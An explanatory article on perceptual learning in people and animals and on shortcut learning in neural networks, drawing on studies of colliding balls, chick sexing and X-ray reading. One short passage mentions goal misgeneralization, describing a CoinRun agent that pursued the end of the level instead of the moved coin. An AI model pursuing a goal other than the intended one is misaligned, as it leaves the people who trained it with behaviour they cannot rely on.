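# Perceptual learning and why neural networks learn the wrong features

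## What is perceptual learning, and what is a shortcut?

Perceptual learning is a lasting change in what a person or animal perceives that results from practice or experience. A novice wine taster can tell red from white, while a connoisseur can tell a Bordeaux from a Californian blend of the same grapes. Poultry sorters learn to tell male chicks from female ones, and radiologists learn to spot cancers that a layperson would miss. Novices and experts receive the same light and chemicals, but experts use properties of that input that novices miss. Psychologists mostly call any property of the input that a learner could use to make a decision a cue, and machine learning researchers call it a feature.

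Artificial neural networks, the programs behind most current AI, also have to learn which features matter. A network often comes to rely on a feature that works during training but fails afterwards. For instance, it may learn to recognise cows by the grass they stand on. Researchers call this shortcut learning, and some have pointed out that animals and students do much the same.

### Changes in perception

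The usual definition of perceptual learning comes from a 1963 survey article by the psychologist Eleanor Gibson, who described it as any "relatively permanent and consistent change in the perception of a stimulus array" that follows practice or experience with it. A stimulus array is the pattern of light, sound or other energy that reaches the senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perceptual Learning* (2017) gives examples of what this definition excludes. After someone stares at a waterfall for a minute, nearby rocks seem to move, but the illusion is not learning because it fades within perhaps half a minute. Cataract surgery changes perception permanently, but not through practice. A person who looks at a table and learns that there is a cup on it has gained a belief, but the way tables and cups look to them has not changed.

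Read strictly, Gibson's wording covers only the stimuli that the learner practised on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perceptual Learning* point out that her own examples go further. They include chick sexing and X-ray reading, where each new case is similar to earlier ones but not identical. The wider interpretation is the useful one, because radiologists need to read X-rays that they did not see in training.

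It is harder to say what makes a change perceptual. A person who improves at a task may see differently or may only judge differently, and philosophers disagree about whether the experience has to change. Some of the better evidence that a change is perceptual comes from its timing. In his review *Perceptual Learning*, Goldstone (1998) cites an experiment in which practice at telling small motions apart altered the brain's electrical response within 100 milliseconds of the stimulus, which is early for a considered judgement. Researchers commonly measure perceptual learning by performance on a task, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes. This measure can also be used for neural networks, because it requires no assumptions about what an experience is like.

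### The dispute of 1955

In *Learning to Perceive or Perceiving to Learn?*, Karen Adolph and Kari Kretch trace the traditional account of perceptual learning back to Bishop Berkeley in the 1700s. On this account, the senses deliver something poor and meaningless, and learning enriches it as the perceiver adds associations, inferences and interpretations until a full percept results.

Eleanor and James Gibson rejected this in 1955. They held that the input is already rich, and that learning consists in "differentiating previously vague impressions". They argued that if learning added material to the input, people's percepts should match the available information less and less as they gained experience. The Gibsons expected the match to improve instead. Wine tasting fits their view well, since the differences a connoisseur detects are present in the chemistry of the wines. So does their own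 experiment, in which people practised identifying scribbles and got better at telling them apart, even though nobody told them whether they were right.

The dispute continued in 1991, when the psychologist Geoffrey Hall argued that many supposed cases of perceptual learning can be explained entirely by associations getting stronger or weaker. Goldstone finds this argument persuasive. People and animals also typically learn to tell things apart faster when each thing is paired with its own name or response.

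The Gibsons' account treats perceptual learning as a problem of selection. Far more information reaches the senses than anyone can use, so the learner has to discover which variables to attend to and which to ignore. Ecological psychologists, who follow the Gibsons in studying perception as a guide to action in natural surroundings, call this process the education of attention. The account explains how a learner comes to detect information that was there all along. It explains less well why a learner might rely on the wrong information, such as the grass in a photograph of a cow, because that was there all along too.

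### Four mechanisms

Goldstone asked what changes inside the learner, and he sorted the evidence under four mechanisms:

- Attention weighting: the learner attends more to features that matter for the task and less to the rest. Expert fencers look more at an opponent's upper trunk, whereas non-experts look more at the upper leg, in a study that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes.
- Imprinting: the learner develops a detector for a stimulus, or part of one, that keeps coming back. Some cells in the inferior temporal cortex respond especially strongly to particular familiar faces.
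- Differentiation: things that once seemed the same come apart. With training, native speakers of Japanese get better at hearing the difference between English /r/ and /l/.
- Unitization: several parts fuse into one unit. A practised reader sees a written word as a whole, which does not happen with a random string of letters.

Attention weighting bears most directly on the choice between features, and people often choose well. When learning new categories, they tend to shift their attention from features that stood out before the experiment to those that reliably predict the category.

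But the weights can persist after they stop being useful. In a 1977 experiment by Richard Shiffrin and Walter Schneider, people practised searching for certain letters. When the same letters later became distractors, they kept capturing attention even though people were trying to ignore them. Imprinting has a similar drawback. Doctors diagnose a skin disorder more easily when it resembles a case they have seen before, even if the resemblance is irrelevant to the diagnosis.

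Perceptual learning, as Goldstone defines it, improves an organism's ability to respond to its environment. But Madeleine Ransom and Goldstone added in 2024 that the benefit depends on the environment where the learning took place, and that the same change can become a liability elsewhere, which is close to a description of a shortcut.

### How a neural network learns from labelled examples

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. An image classifier takes in the brightness of every pixel, computes weighted sums of those values, passes the results through a simple non-linear function, and repeats this over several layers. It then outputs a score for each category, such as "cow" or "camel".

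In supervised training, engineers give the network images together with the right answers. They measure its average error, or loss, over the *n* training examples:

L(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_w(x_i), y_i)

Here x_i is an image, y_i is its label, f_w(x_i) is the network's output with weights w, and ℓ is a penalty that grows as the output gets further from the label. The training program works out, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this step many thousands of times.

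The training procedure doesn't specify features such as grass, horns or legs. Deep networks (networks with many layers) build their own features as they reduce the loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that in supervised learning engineers program in the features the machine should look for, which is true of some older systems but wrong for deep networks. Goldstone was already describing the inner units of neural networks as acquired feature detectors in 1998. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, most computational models of human perceptual learning are neural networks, because small weight changes suit the slow pace at which people improve. The two fields therefore share some mathematics, but that doesn't mean a brain and an image classifier will pick the same feature when more than one would work.

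Often, more than one feature fits the training data. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The answer given by shape, s(x), and the answer given by position, p(x), therefore both matched the correct answer y for every training image x. A rule that follows s and a rule that follows p produce identical outputs on all *n* images, so they have identical losses, and adding a million more images of the same kind would not change that. Nothing in the training set shows which feature the trainer meant the network to use.

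The training pictures can be sorted by either shape or position, so something other than the data must determine which one a learner uses. People usually use shape, but the network used position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers put stars and moons in new places. This is unsurprising because the network had a separate weight for every pixel, so it could in principle solve the task by adding up the brightness in two corners and subtracting the brightness in the other two. Recognising a shape wherever it appears is much harder. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position in the image, could not have taken this shortcut. Inductive bias is the term for everything besides the training examples' labels that inclines a learner to one solution over another, including its architecture and the method of adjusting its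 weights.

Two properties of a feature help describe such cases. The first is predictivity, which is how well the feature alone gives the right answer on the training data. Suppose a training set holds 100 photographs of cows, 95 of them on grass, and 100 of camels, 5 of them on grass. The rule "grass means cow" is right for 190 of the 200 photographs, so grass has a predictivity of 95%. The animal's shape might reach 100%, and a learner that chose features by predictivity alone would use shape.

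Availability, or salience, is how easily a learner picks up a feature, regardless of how well the feature predicts. Grass is more available than a cow's outline because it covers much of the picture in one colour and texture, while the outline changes with every pose. Availability also depends on the learner, as the stars and moons example shows. A more available feature can keep a learner from picking up a more predictive one. Psychologists have long known a version of this effect in animals, called overshadowing, in which the more salient of two cues reduces what the animal learns about the other.

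### Shortcuts and conflict tests

Researchers usually test a network on a random part of the data that they set aside before training. This detects a network that has only memorised its examples, but not one that relies on grass to recognise cows, because the cows in the test pictures also stand on grass.

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on the training data and on ordinary tests but fails when conditions change. The shortcut feature is what such a rule relies on. The intended feature is the one the trainer wants the network to use because it stays reliable in new conditions. They concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". For most complex problems nobody can write it down, which is why people resort to training.

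A conflict test uses examples in which features that agreed in training point to different answers. In a picture of a cow on a beach, the animal points to "cow" and the background points elsewhere. Image classifiers of the years before 2020 failed on pictures like this, and a network could label an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. The hillside error is more informative, because a network might misclassify the cow merely because the picture is unusual, while a rule based on grass would predict sheep on an empty hill. A picture that combines the shape of a cat with the skin of an elephant is informative in the same way. Standard networks of the time answered "elephant", which shows that they used the skin rather than the shape.

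Experimenters had this kind of trouble with animals long before they had it with networks. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by slight differences in the colour of its walls, but were actually smelling the paint. Rats have at best crude colour vision, and their apparent ability to distinguish the colours disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell. The smell of the paint was perfectly correlated with its colour, and smell was a much more available feature for the rats.

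The story is good, but the evidence for it is thin. Its only source is a personal communication from Nicholas Rawlins to one of the paper's authors in the early 1990s, which Rawlins confirmed by email in 2019. In *Feynman’s Maze-Running Story*, the writer Gwern recounts asking whether Rawlins had seen it firsthand. The paper's second author replied that it had happened in Rawlins's own laboratory at Oxford, but did not supply a published experiment that anyone could check.

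Other evidence supports the general point better. A 1935 textbook by Norman Maier and Theodore Schneirla describes experiments by John Shepard at the University of Michigan, in which rats learned mazes that should have been too uniform to learn. Shepard concluded that the rats were using the sound of their own footsteps, which varied across the floor.

Networks that act rather than classify, such as those that play games or steer robots, can go wrong in a related way. Goal misgeneralization happens when a trained agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the intended one. For example, an agent trained on the video game CoinRun with the coin at the end of the level kept running to the end after researchers moved the coin.

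How much of this can the psychology of perceptual learning explain, and does it offer any guidance on training a network to pick the intended feature? The likeness between a rat in a painted maze and a classifier looking at grass is so far an analogy. It would be more convincing if the same equations described both learners, or if people and networks behaved alike in the same experiment.

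## How do people come to drop a misleading cue for a reliable one?

The Gibsons' account doesn't explain why a learner would give up a cue such as the grass behind a cow. Ecological psychologists later studied this problem by showing people computer animations of two colliding balls and asking which was heavier. Novices often rely on cues that are only loosely related to mass. Many switch to better cues with practice and feedback, but whether they do depends heavily on which collisions they practise with.

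### Information that physical law guarantees

Ecological psychology starts from the claim that the pattern of light at an observer's eye depends lawfully on the surrounding surfaces, because surfaces reflect light in ways that physics could in principle work out point by point. An observer sensitive to this pattern can perceive the surfaces without guessing at them. Ecological psychologists call this direct perception.

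A specifying variable is a perceivable pattern that physical law ties to the property a person is judging. A non-specifying variable merely correlates with that property in some situations. Smoke, for instance, makes fire likely but doesn't guarantee it.

The law that makes a cue reliable need not hold everywhere. De Carvalho and Rolla (2020), in *An Enactive-Ecological Approach to Information and Uncertainty*, give the example of sharks, which find prey by an electric field that pulses with the prey's breathing. Where sharks live, such a field always comes from something edible. An engineer could presumably build a device that produces the same field, but sharks don't normally meet one. De Carvalho and Rolla therefore say the field specifies food locally. They reject the view that merely probable correlations are enough to explain perception, though other ecological psychologists accept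 probabilistic information.

Through the education of attention, learners often move from a non-specifying variable to a specifying one. According to *Perceptual information supports transfer of learning in coordinated rhythmic movement*, they often begin with simple variables such as speed or distance, which work within a limited range, and switch to more complex ones, such as the time left before contact, after training with feedback. What they learn can be specific to one way of acting. *The History and Philosophy of Ecological Psychology* describes Karen Adolph's finding that infants who had learned to judge slopes while crawling had to learn again once they could walk.

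### Which ball is heavier?

Suppose balls A and B, with masses m_A and m_B, collide on a surface with negligible friction. Each pushes the other equally hard in the opposite direction, so total momentum (mass times velocity, summed over both balls) stays the same. It follows that

m_A / m_B = |Δv_B| / |Δv_A|

where Δv is the change in a ball's velocity, including any change of direction. The heavier ball changes its velocity less. The equation holds at any approach speed and however bouncy the balls are, so the ratio of velocity changes is a specifying variable for relative mass.

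Two simpler cues are exit speed and scatter angle. People who use them judge the lighter ball to be the one that leaves the collision faster or the one whose path turns more, respectively. Both rules make some sense, because a collision changes a light ball's motion more than a heavy one's. But both ignore how the balls were moving beforehand.

In the following made-up collision, each pair of numbers gives a ball's velocity to the right and upwards, in centimetres per second. Negative numbers mean left or down.

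| | Ball A | Ball B |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity before | (8, 0) | (−2, 0) |
| Velocity after | (−1, −3) | (4, 2) |
| Exit speed | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| Scatter angle | 108° | 153° |
| Change in velocity | (−9, −3) | (6, 2) |
| Size of the change | 9.5 | 6.3 |

Ball B leaves faster and turns more, so an observer who relied on either simple cue would judge it to be the lighter ball. But A's velocity changed 1.5 times as much as B's, which means B is 1.5 times as heavy as A.

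Exit speed can also be a perfect guide. Suppose the balls always meet head-on at the same speed u, bounce without losing energy, and never differ in mass by more than a factor of three. If r is m_A / m_B, then B's exit speed minus A's is

4u(r − 1) / (r + 1)

This difference is zero when the balls have equal mass and rises steadily with r, so within this set of collisions, exit speed gives the mass ratio exactly. In the earlier example, the position of the stars and moons was also a perfect guide until the researchers moved them.

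By de Carvalho and Rolla's standard, exit speed would arguably specify mass locally in this set, as the electric field does for the shark. An observer who relied on it would make no mistake until someone changed the approach speeds. Calling a variable non-specifying therefore involves judging which situations the observer should be able to handle, and Geirhos and colleagues' idea of an intended solution involves the same judgement.

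### The colliding-balls experiments

In *Learning to Visually Perceive the Relative Mass of Colliding Balls*, Jacobs, Runeson and Michaels (2001) varied how the cues related to mass during practice, then looked at which cues people's judgements followed.

In Experiment 1, people practised on collisions they could already judge accurately using the cue they started with, such as exit speed, and they did not switch to another. The specifying variable was available throughout practice, but they had no reason to look for it.

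This is the human result that most resembles a shortcut. The learner kept the cue because it worked in training, but it would fail once conditions changed.

Experiment 2 compared two ways of getting people to stop using the misleading cues. The first held exit speed and scatter angle constant during practice. People can't use a cue that never varies to tell collisions apart, so this suppressed the use of those cues, but it did not teach people to drop them. The second let the cues vary but made them uncorrelated with mass, so students who relied on exit speed were often told they were wrong. This did teach people to drop the misleading cues. Some moved to a better variable, while others found nothing useful to replace the old ones.

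Experiments 3a and 3b each made a different cue uncorrelated with mass, and in both the students learned not to rely on that cue. This makes it less likely that practice had simply made them more careful in general, since the cue they dropped depended on which one had become useless.

People can be just as selective when judging numbers of dots. In an experiment reported in *How learning influences non-symbolic numerical processing*, feedback taught people that the diameter of the dots was uninformative, and they appeared to apply this in a later test too. But they were still influenced by the convex hull, the outline around the whole group of dots.

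A simple learning rule would produce much the same pattern as the colliding balls. Let m be the relative mass and c the value of a cue, both measured from their averages over the practice set. Suppose the learner's judgement is wc, where w is the weight they give the cue. The error on one collision is then

e = wc − m

To lower the average squared error, the learner should reduce w when the average of e × c is positive and raise it when that average is negative. The rule leads to different results in the different practice sets:

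- If the cue predicts mass perfectly and the learner has the right w, every error is zero and the weight stays where it is.
- If the cue is constant, c is zero on every collision. The average of e × c is zero whatever the weight, so the learner finishes practice with the old weight intact.
- If the cue varies but does not correlate with mass, the average of e × c equals w times the average of c². This is positive for as long as w is positive, so the weight shrinks towards zero.

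The rule may also explain why some students found no useful cue in Experiment 2. It can adjust the weight of a cue the learner already detects, but it cannot make them notice a new one. A neural network trained on squared error adjusts its weights by the same arithmetic, although its inner layers can also build new features. The rule was matched to the students' behaviour after the fact, and other rules might fit equally well. It could still explain why the choice of practice examples mattered so much. Machine learning researchers do something similar when they balance training data so that the background no longer predicts the animal.

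Such experiments can rest on small groups of people who differ widely in how much they learn. In *Mode Transition and Change in Variable Use in Perceptual Learning*, Hajnal, Grocki and colleagues (2006) asked eight students to judge how hard an animated stick figure was pulling on a bar. Their average score rose from 61% to 81% with practice and feedback, but one student went from 33% to 79% and another fell from 72% to 64%.

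The stick-figure study supports the main point about practice sets. To avoid rewarding people for using the wrong variable, Hajnal and colleagues chose a set of pulls that kept the correlations among the variables as low as possible, although the puller's top speed still correlated strongly with force. They mention in a footnote that an earlier study by Jacobs found little learning with a less constrained set of pulls.

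### Direct learning

These experiments show that people change cues when feedback reveals that the one they're using is misleading, but not how they find the better cue among so many possible variables. Jacobs and Michaels proposed an answer in 2007 with a theory they called direct learning.

Jacobs and Michaels distinguished three changes that come with practice, according to the blog post *Direct Learning (Jacobs & Michaels, 2007)* (2017). People may change what they are trying to do, which is called the education of intention. They may change which variable they use for a given aim, which is the education of attention. And they may adjust how they translate a given variable's values into judgements or movements, which is calibration. A person who relies on exit speed could become very well calibrated to it and still be using the wrong variable.

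The distinctive part of the theory concerns the education of attention. Instead of a list of separate cues, Jacobs and Michaels imagined a continuous space in which every point is a possible variable. They illustrated it with an earlier experiment on pulling figures, in which the simple cues were the top speed of the puller's centre of mass and the furthest distance it moved. They combined these into

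E_φ = cos(φ) × speed + sin(φ) × displacement

The angle φ determines the mix of speed and displacement in the variable. At φ = 0 the variable is speed alone, and at φ = π/2 (about 1.57) it is displacement alone. Every other angle gives a blend of the two, and a learner can in principle be anywhere on the line.

Hajnal and colleagues used the same set of pulls and reported how its variables correlate. Force correlates .74 with speed and −.05 with displacement, while speed and displacement correlate .62 with each other. If both are put on a common scale, the correlation between E_φ and force is

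(.74 cos φ − .05 sin φ) / √(1 + 1.24 sin φ cos φ)

This reaches its maximum of about .98 near φ = −0.58, which amounts to speed minus about two thirds of displacement. (The blog post gives the best value as about 0.5, apparently having lost a minus sign.)

The puller's speed has a correlation of .74 with force. Subtracting displacement from speed raises the correlation to .98, even though displacement alone is almost useless for judging force. The subtraction removes the part of speed that is related to how far the puller moves rather than how hard they pull. A learner who tested cues one at a time and kept the best would settle on speed and never discover that combining the two cues works better.

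Jacobs and Michaels then asked what could guide a learner from speed to the better blend. They proposed that the environment supplies information for learning, in the form of detectable patterns that indicate how to change the variable one is using. This avoids assuming a teacher inside the head who already knows the answer, since that teacher's knowledge would itself need explaining. They drew the information as a field of arrows across the space, with each arrow pointing towards the specifying variable and longer arrows further away from it.

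The pulling task gives a possible example of such information. Suppose someone judges force from speed alone, as accurately as speed allows, and is told the true force after each pull. Given the correlations above, they will tend to overestimate force when displacement is large, and their errors will correlate about .76 with displacement. Someone who could detect this pattern over several trials would know to lower their estimate for a given speed as displacement increases. The pattern is an average of error times cue, the same quantity that drives the simple rule above.

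### Objections and a test

Ecological psychologists still work on the theory of direct learning, and Hafkamp and Jacobs recently wrote a chapter on it, *Direct learning*, in the *Routledge International Handbook of Ecological Psychology* (2026). But the theory's boldest claim had very little direct support at first.

The 2007 paper reanalysed earlier experiments. Jacobs and Michaels conceded that their argument "does not prove that the information fields are embodied in ambient energy arrays" (quoted in the blog post *Evaluating 'Direct Learning'*, 2017). They thought ecological psychologists should assume that information for learning exists and work from there.

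The blogger, who is also an ecological psychologist, had two more specific worries. First, direct learning looks very much like cue combination, the rival theory in which the brain adds up several imperfect cues and gives more weight to the better ones. The formula for E_φ is a weighted sum of two cues, and it would be the same if the brain did the adding. The ecological account requires each weighted sum to exist as a pattern in the light itself, and nobody had shown that it does. Second, the formula was only one of many possible ways to combine speed and displacement.

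The other worry was that what looks like a continuous path through the space could be a person switching more and more often from one cue to another. Researchers estimate a learner's position by finding the blend that most closely matches the learner's judgements over a whole block of trials. Suppose a person uses speed on half the trials and the best blend on the other half. Their results for the block would look roughly as if they had used φ = −0.3 throughout, even though they never used that variable. The blogger prefers perturbation experiments, in which the researcher disturbs one variable and sees whether behaviour changes. A conflict test relies on the same idea.

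Michaels and colleagues put the theory to a purpose-built test in 2008, which the blog post *A Test of Direct Learning (Michaels et al, 2008)* (2017) describes. Nine people held rods that they could not see and judged their length by swinging them. Earlier work had found that two measures of how an object resists turning, I₁ and I₃, accounted for over 90% of the variation in such judgements. The researchers combined them into an information space:

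E(b, c) = b ln(I₁) + c ln(I₃)

People were already too good at the task to have much left to learn. So the researchers first gave them two blocks of false feedback, which rewarded a variable other than the one that specifies length. After a test, they gave two blocks of correct feedback and a second test. On average, people moved towards the variable that the false feedback rewarded, then back towards the better one. Evidently, people can learn a bad cue in the same way as a good one if the feedback rewards it.

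No one performed better than their estimated position in the space should allow, which suggests that the researchers had chosen a suitable space. The learners' movements also correlated strongly with the predicted field of arrows, but individual paths were much less tidy. One person started in the wrong direction and then turned round. Another reached the specifying variable and then drifted away. A third moved the wrong way during both blocks of correct feedback but ended up in the right place on the final test.

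The researchers also proposed the relation between a person's errors and the masses of the rods as a candidate for the information that guides learning. It produced arrows of the right kind, but its correlation with what people did was only .396, which accounts for about 16% of the variation. The researchers concluded that it was not the right variable.

The 2008 experiment gives decent support to the information space as a way to describe learning, but much weaker support to the claim that learners detect information about where to move in that space. They might instead use trial and error, or something like gradient descent, the step-by-step reduction of error that trains neural networks. Michaels and colleagues compared the gradient account with their own candidate and found that the gradient account did not explain the results best, but the blogger points out that their candidate had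 also failed.

### Do experts stop inferring?

Direct learning assumes that perception is direct from the start, even when a novice is using a poor variable. In a 2000 study of colliding balls, Runeson, Juslin and Olsson disagreed, arguing that novices infer mass from simple cues, whereas experts perceive it directly from more complex patterns. On their view, practice changes the variable people use and also shifts the process from inference to direct perception.

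Part of Runeson and colleagues' evidence came from how confident people were in their answers. People tend to be underconfident in sensory tasks, such as judging which of two lines is longer, and overconfident or about right in cognitive tasks, such as judging whether France or Nigeria has more people. The researchers subtracted the percentage of correct answers from average confidence. For the colliding balls, the difference went from around zero before practice to −11 percentage points afterwards, which means people had become underconfident, as they tend to be in sensory tasks.

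Hajnal and colleagues found a similar drop with the pulling figures, though from a higher starting point. Their eight students were 15.8 points overconfident before practice and 2.4 points after. The statistical support is rather weak, because the researchers halved the p-value to get .035, and without the halving it would miss the usual 5% threshold.

They also offered an explanation that involves no change of process. Suppose two people are equally good at detecting the variable they are using, and both report 85% confidence. The first uses a specifying variable, gets 85% of the answers right, and seems well calibrated. The second uses top speed, gets 65% right, and seems overconfident by 20 points. Both may have assessed their own perception accurately, but the researcher scored the second person on a variable they weren't using. If practice moves people from top speed to the specifying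 variable, their overconfidence will fall even if they perceive directly throughout.

To test this, Hajnal and colleagues gave two more groups of eight students feedback based on speed or displacement instead of force. Relative confidence depended on how the researchers defined good performance, so they concluded that overconfidence is not a reliable sign of inference. They did not reject the idea of a transition from inference to perception, but they argued that ecological psychology also needs a theory of how people change which variable they use within direct perception. Jacobs and Michaels were trying to provide such a theory.

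The strongest challenge comes from outside the ecological tradition. *Testing Bayesian and heuristic predictions of mass judgments of colliding objects* (Sanborn, 2014) compares two accounts of how people infer the masses of colliding balls. In the leading heuristic account, by David Gilden and Dennis Proffitt, people use simple rules about how the balls move after the collision. The other is a "noisy Newton" model, in which people see the velocities imprecisely and combine them with prior expectations using the correct laws of mechanics. This model can produce the same biases as the simple rules.

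Sanborn tested the two accounts against each other by making one of the balls invisible after the collision. The heuristic model predicts that people will then do no better than chance, because they cannot compare the two final velocities. The noisy Newton model predicts that they will still beat chance by using the motion they can see. People did better than chance, and their pattern of answers followed the noisy Newton model.

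This is awkward for a purely direct account as well. With one final velocity missing, the display no longer shows both of the velocity changes that determine the mass ratio, so people cannot have been detecting that ratio. An ecological psychologist could reply that they used a non-specifying variable in what they could still see, which would fit the evidence from novices. But this reply makes the theories harder to tell apart, because someone making a sensible inference would also use a variable that correlates with mass in familiar collisions.

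## What do chicken sexers and chess players learn to look at, and can it be taught?

Some of the students who judged colliding balls learned from feedback that their cue was misleading, but not where to look instead. A teacher who knew the right cue could have told them. Research on experts gives some idea of how well such instruction works. Chick sexing is the best-known case, partly because many writers have described it as a skill that nobody can put into words.

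### Sorting day-old chicks

Egg producers have no use for male chicks, which eat feed and keep the females away from it. But the comb that distinguishes a rooster appears only about a month after hatching. In the 1920s the Japanese found a way to tell the sexes apart on the first day. The sexer holds the chick in one hand, squeezes out the contents of its bowel, and spreads the opening to expose a bump the size of a pinhead, called the bead. *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987) reports that professionals sort about 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy and look at each bead for about half a second.

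In the popular story, chicken sexers can't explain how they tell males from females. Eagleman, in *Your brain knows a lot more than you realize*, writes that the professionals could not say what the cues were, and that they taught apprentices just by telling them "yes" or "no" after each chick. Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, offers some supporting testimony from a sexer describing a difficult bird: "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel."

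The five professionals Biederman and Shiffrar interviewed could explain more. They said they looked at the bead, and some sexers described male beads as "round" and female ones as "pointy". Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, circled the critical area on a set of pictures when the researchers asked him to. Eagleman's account of the training is about right, though. None of the five remembered seeing even a simple diagram. They had learned by sexing live birds while an expert checked their work.

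### One minute of instruction

Biederman had looked at a published figure of chick genitals on and off for almost twenty years without seeing what distinguished the males. With Carlson's circles to guide them, he and Shiffrar found that the male bead bulges outwards, while the female bead is flat or curves inwards. This difference is visible from almost any angle, whereas apparent length and degree of curvature change as an object turns.

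To find out whether the contrast was enough, they asked students and faculty members who knew nothing about chick sexing to classify 18 pictures, nine of each sex. Half of the participants then spent about a minute reading instructions that explained where to find the bead and included sketches of the shapes, with males round like a ball or a watermelon and females either flat or pointed like an upside-down pine tree. Everyone then classified the pictures again in a different order. Nobody received feedback.

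Accuracy rose from 60.5% to 84% with instruction. Among 16 people who took the test twice without instruction, accuracy fell from 59% to 54%. The five professionals, who had worked full-time for an average of 24 years, scored 72%.

Biederman and Shiffrar also worked out how often each group got each picture right, and correlated the groups' scores across the 18 pictures. Before instruction, the correlation between novices and professionals was .21. Afterwards it was .82, which means that the novices were now largely failing on the same pictures as the professionals. This is better evidence than the rise in accuracy that the two groups were using similar information. (Two halves of the professional group correlated only .57 with each other, but each half contained just two or three people, so their averages were bound to be noisy.)

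On their first attempt, the novices did slightly better than guessing. Most of them seem to have relied on a cue that was easy to see, taking a prominent bead as a sign of a male. Male beads are usually larger, so the rule has some value, but it fails for males with small beads and for females with large ones that curve inwards. After a minute of reading, the novices switched to a better cue.

They had not become professionals, however. The pictures came from 1940s articles meant to illustrate rare and difficult types. Weighting the results by how common each type is in a flock gives expected scores of 90% for the instructed novices and 84% for the professionals, who do much better at work. Biederman and Shiffrar suspect that the photographs caused much of this shortfall. With a live chick, a sexer can squeeze and release the bead to bring out its shape. In one photograph, an inward-curving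 bead appears to bulge, and all five professionals got it wrong. The novices therefore matched the experts on a test that excluded part of the experts' skill, and they had not learned to handle a chick.

Rare types also take much longer to learn. The professionals estimated that they needed about 2.4 months to reach 95% accuracy, but between two and six years to reach their best level, which averaged 99.4%. This difference in accuracy could affect a sexer's pay. In the 1960s one hatchery paid its sexers 1 cent for each correct bird and charged them 35 cents for each error. At those rates a sexer with 95% accuracy would lose 80 cents on every 100 birds, while one with 99.4% accuracy would earn 78 cents.

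When the bead's shape isn't clear, the simple rule doesn't help much. Biederman and Shiffrar think sexers then recognise the bird as an instance of a type they have met before, and use features that matter only for that type. The professionals did say they matched birds to "types", though their estimates of the number ranged from 45 for each sex to over 1,000. An album of rare types might shorten the years of practice, but the researchers did not test this.

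### Why experts can't always explain themselves

Horsey argues that chicken sexers are not unusual in being unable to explain their judgements. People recognise chairs and tigers quickly and accurately, and they can't say how they do that either. Such judgements feel like a single impression, but he thinks they depend on separate features. His best evidence comes from reading experiments in which people are asked whether a word names a flower. They often wrongly accept "rows", which sounds like "rose", so they must be converting letters into sounds, even though they feel as if they recognise the whole word at a glance.

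Experienced birdwatchers identify a distant bird by its overall look, which they call its "jizz". Horsey tells of a crowd that gathered to see a wader whose jizz nobody recognised. When it landed close by, it turned out to be a very common species that had lost its tail.

The puzzle for Horsey is why chick sexing is so hard to learn when recognising tigers is so easy. He proposes that people learn without effort which features go with which category, but only for features they attend to. With faces and animals their attention goes to useful places by itself, whereas with chicks someone has to direct it, after which automatic learning can do the rest. (Some machine learning researchers have tried the equivalent with networks, by marking the parts of an image that the network should use.)

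This fits the one-minute experiment well and would also explain why some of the colliding-balls students found no replacement for the cue they had dropped. There is less direct evidence for it, since Horsey relies mainly on experiments suggesting that people learn unconsciously only about information they are attending to.

### An hour of X-rays

Trainee radiologists often learn by rules and may not find out straight away whether they have read an image correctly. Chen, HolcDorf and colleagues (2017), in *Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs*, instead tested training with many examples, immediate feedback and no rules. In six experiments, 142 novices, mostly undergraduates, judged whether the bone was broken in a series of hip X-rays. Half of the images showed a fracture, which surgeons had confirmed. After each mistake, the program displayed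 the image again, with arrows pointing to the fracture if there was one.

Novices who took a test before training got 55.9% right. Training ranged from 200 to 1,280 images, and longer training generally gave better results. The average novice never caught up with the radiologists, or even first- and second-year radiology trainees. After the longest training, novices averaged about 90%, compared with 94% for experts.

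More strikingly, Chen and colleagues estimated that the five best novices in each experiment would match qualified radiologists after 1,121 images, which takes about 52 minutes. To reduce the role of luck, they chose the top five by the first half of the final test and scored them on the second half. They also argued that the best novices are the fairer comparison because radiologists are selected for ability too. That is reasonable, but the benchmark was only five radiologists, and the task was a yes-or-no question about one part of one bone.

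The novices had no rules to follow, but each time they missed a fracture, the arrows showed them where it was. So they were getting some instruction about where to look.

Simple neural networks tend to learn faster from difficult examples, so Chen and colleagues expected people to do the same. They picked 62 images that earlier novices had usually found hard and showed each one four times. People trained on these 248 trials did worse than people who had seen 200 images chosen at random. The researchers attribute this to the hard images being unrepresentative of those in the test. The small number of different images may also have contributed, although in another comparison 320 images shown twice worked as well as 640 shown once.

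### Where pointing out the features didn't help

Marris, Perfors and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of different perceptual training methods*, gave novices the harder task of grading the fat in a liver from 1 (normal) to 7 (severe) using four ultrasound views. There was no objective measure of the right grade, so the researchers used the average judgement of five experts. An individual expert differed from the others' average by 0.75 of a grade.

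In the first experiment, 90 people graded 400 livers over four sessions and were told the correct grade after each one. Their average error fell by about 0.7 of a grade, mostly in the first session, but remained about 0.45 above the experts' error. A second group of 71 people saw two livers side by side, were given both grades, and had to decide which liver had which. Their error fell by only half as much. The experiment was not entirely fair to side-by-side comparison, because the final test required this group to give grades, which they had not practised, and they had seen only two views of each liver during training.

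When the researchers then asked the experts what they looked at, the experts named three features: the brightness of the background tissue, the white lines along the blood vessels, and the difference in brightness between the upper and lower tissue. The researchers next trained 200 new people in four groups, with each person practising on 90 livers. One group received feedback with arrows, circles and short descriptions of the features. A second learned to use the features one at a time, a third had both kinds of help, and a fourth had neither. All four groups improved by similar amounts, and their average error at the end was 1.45 grades, almost twice that of the experts.

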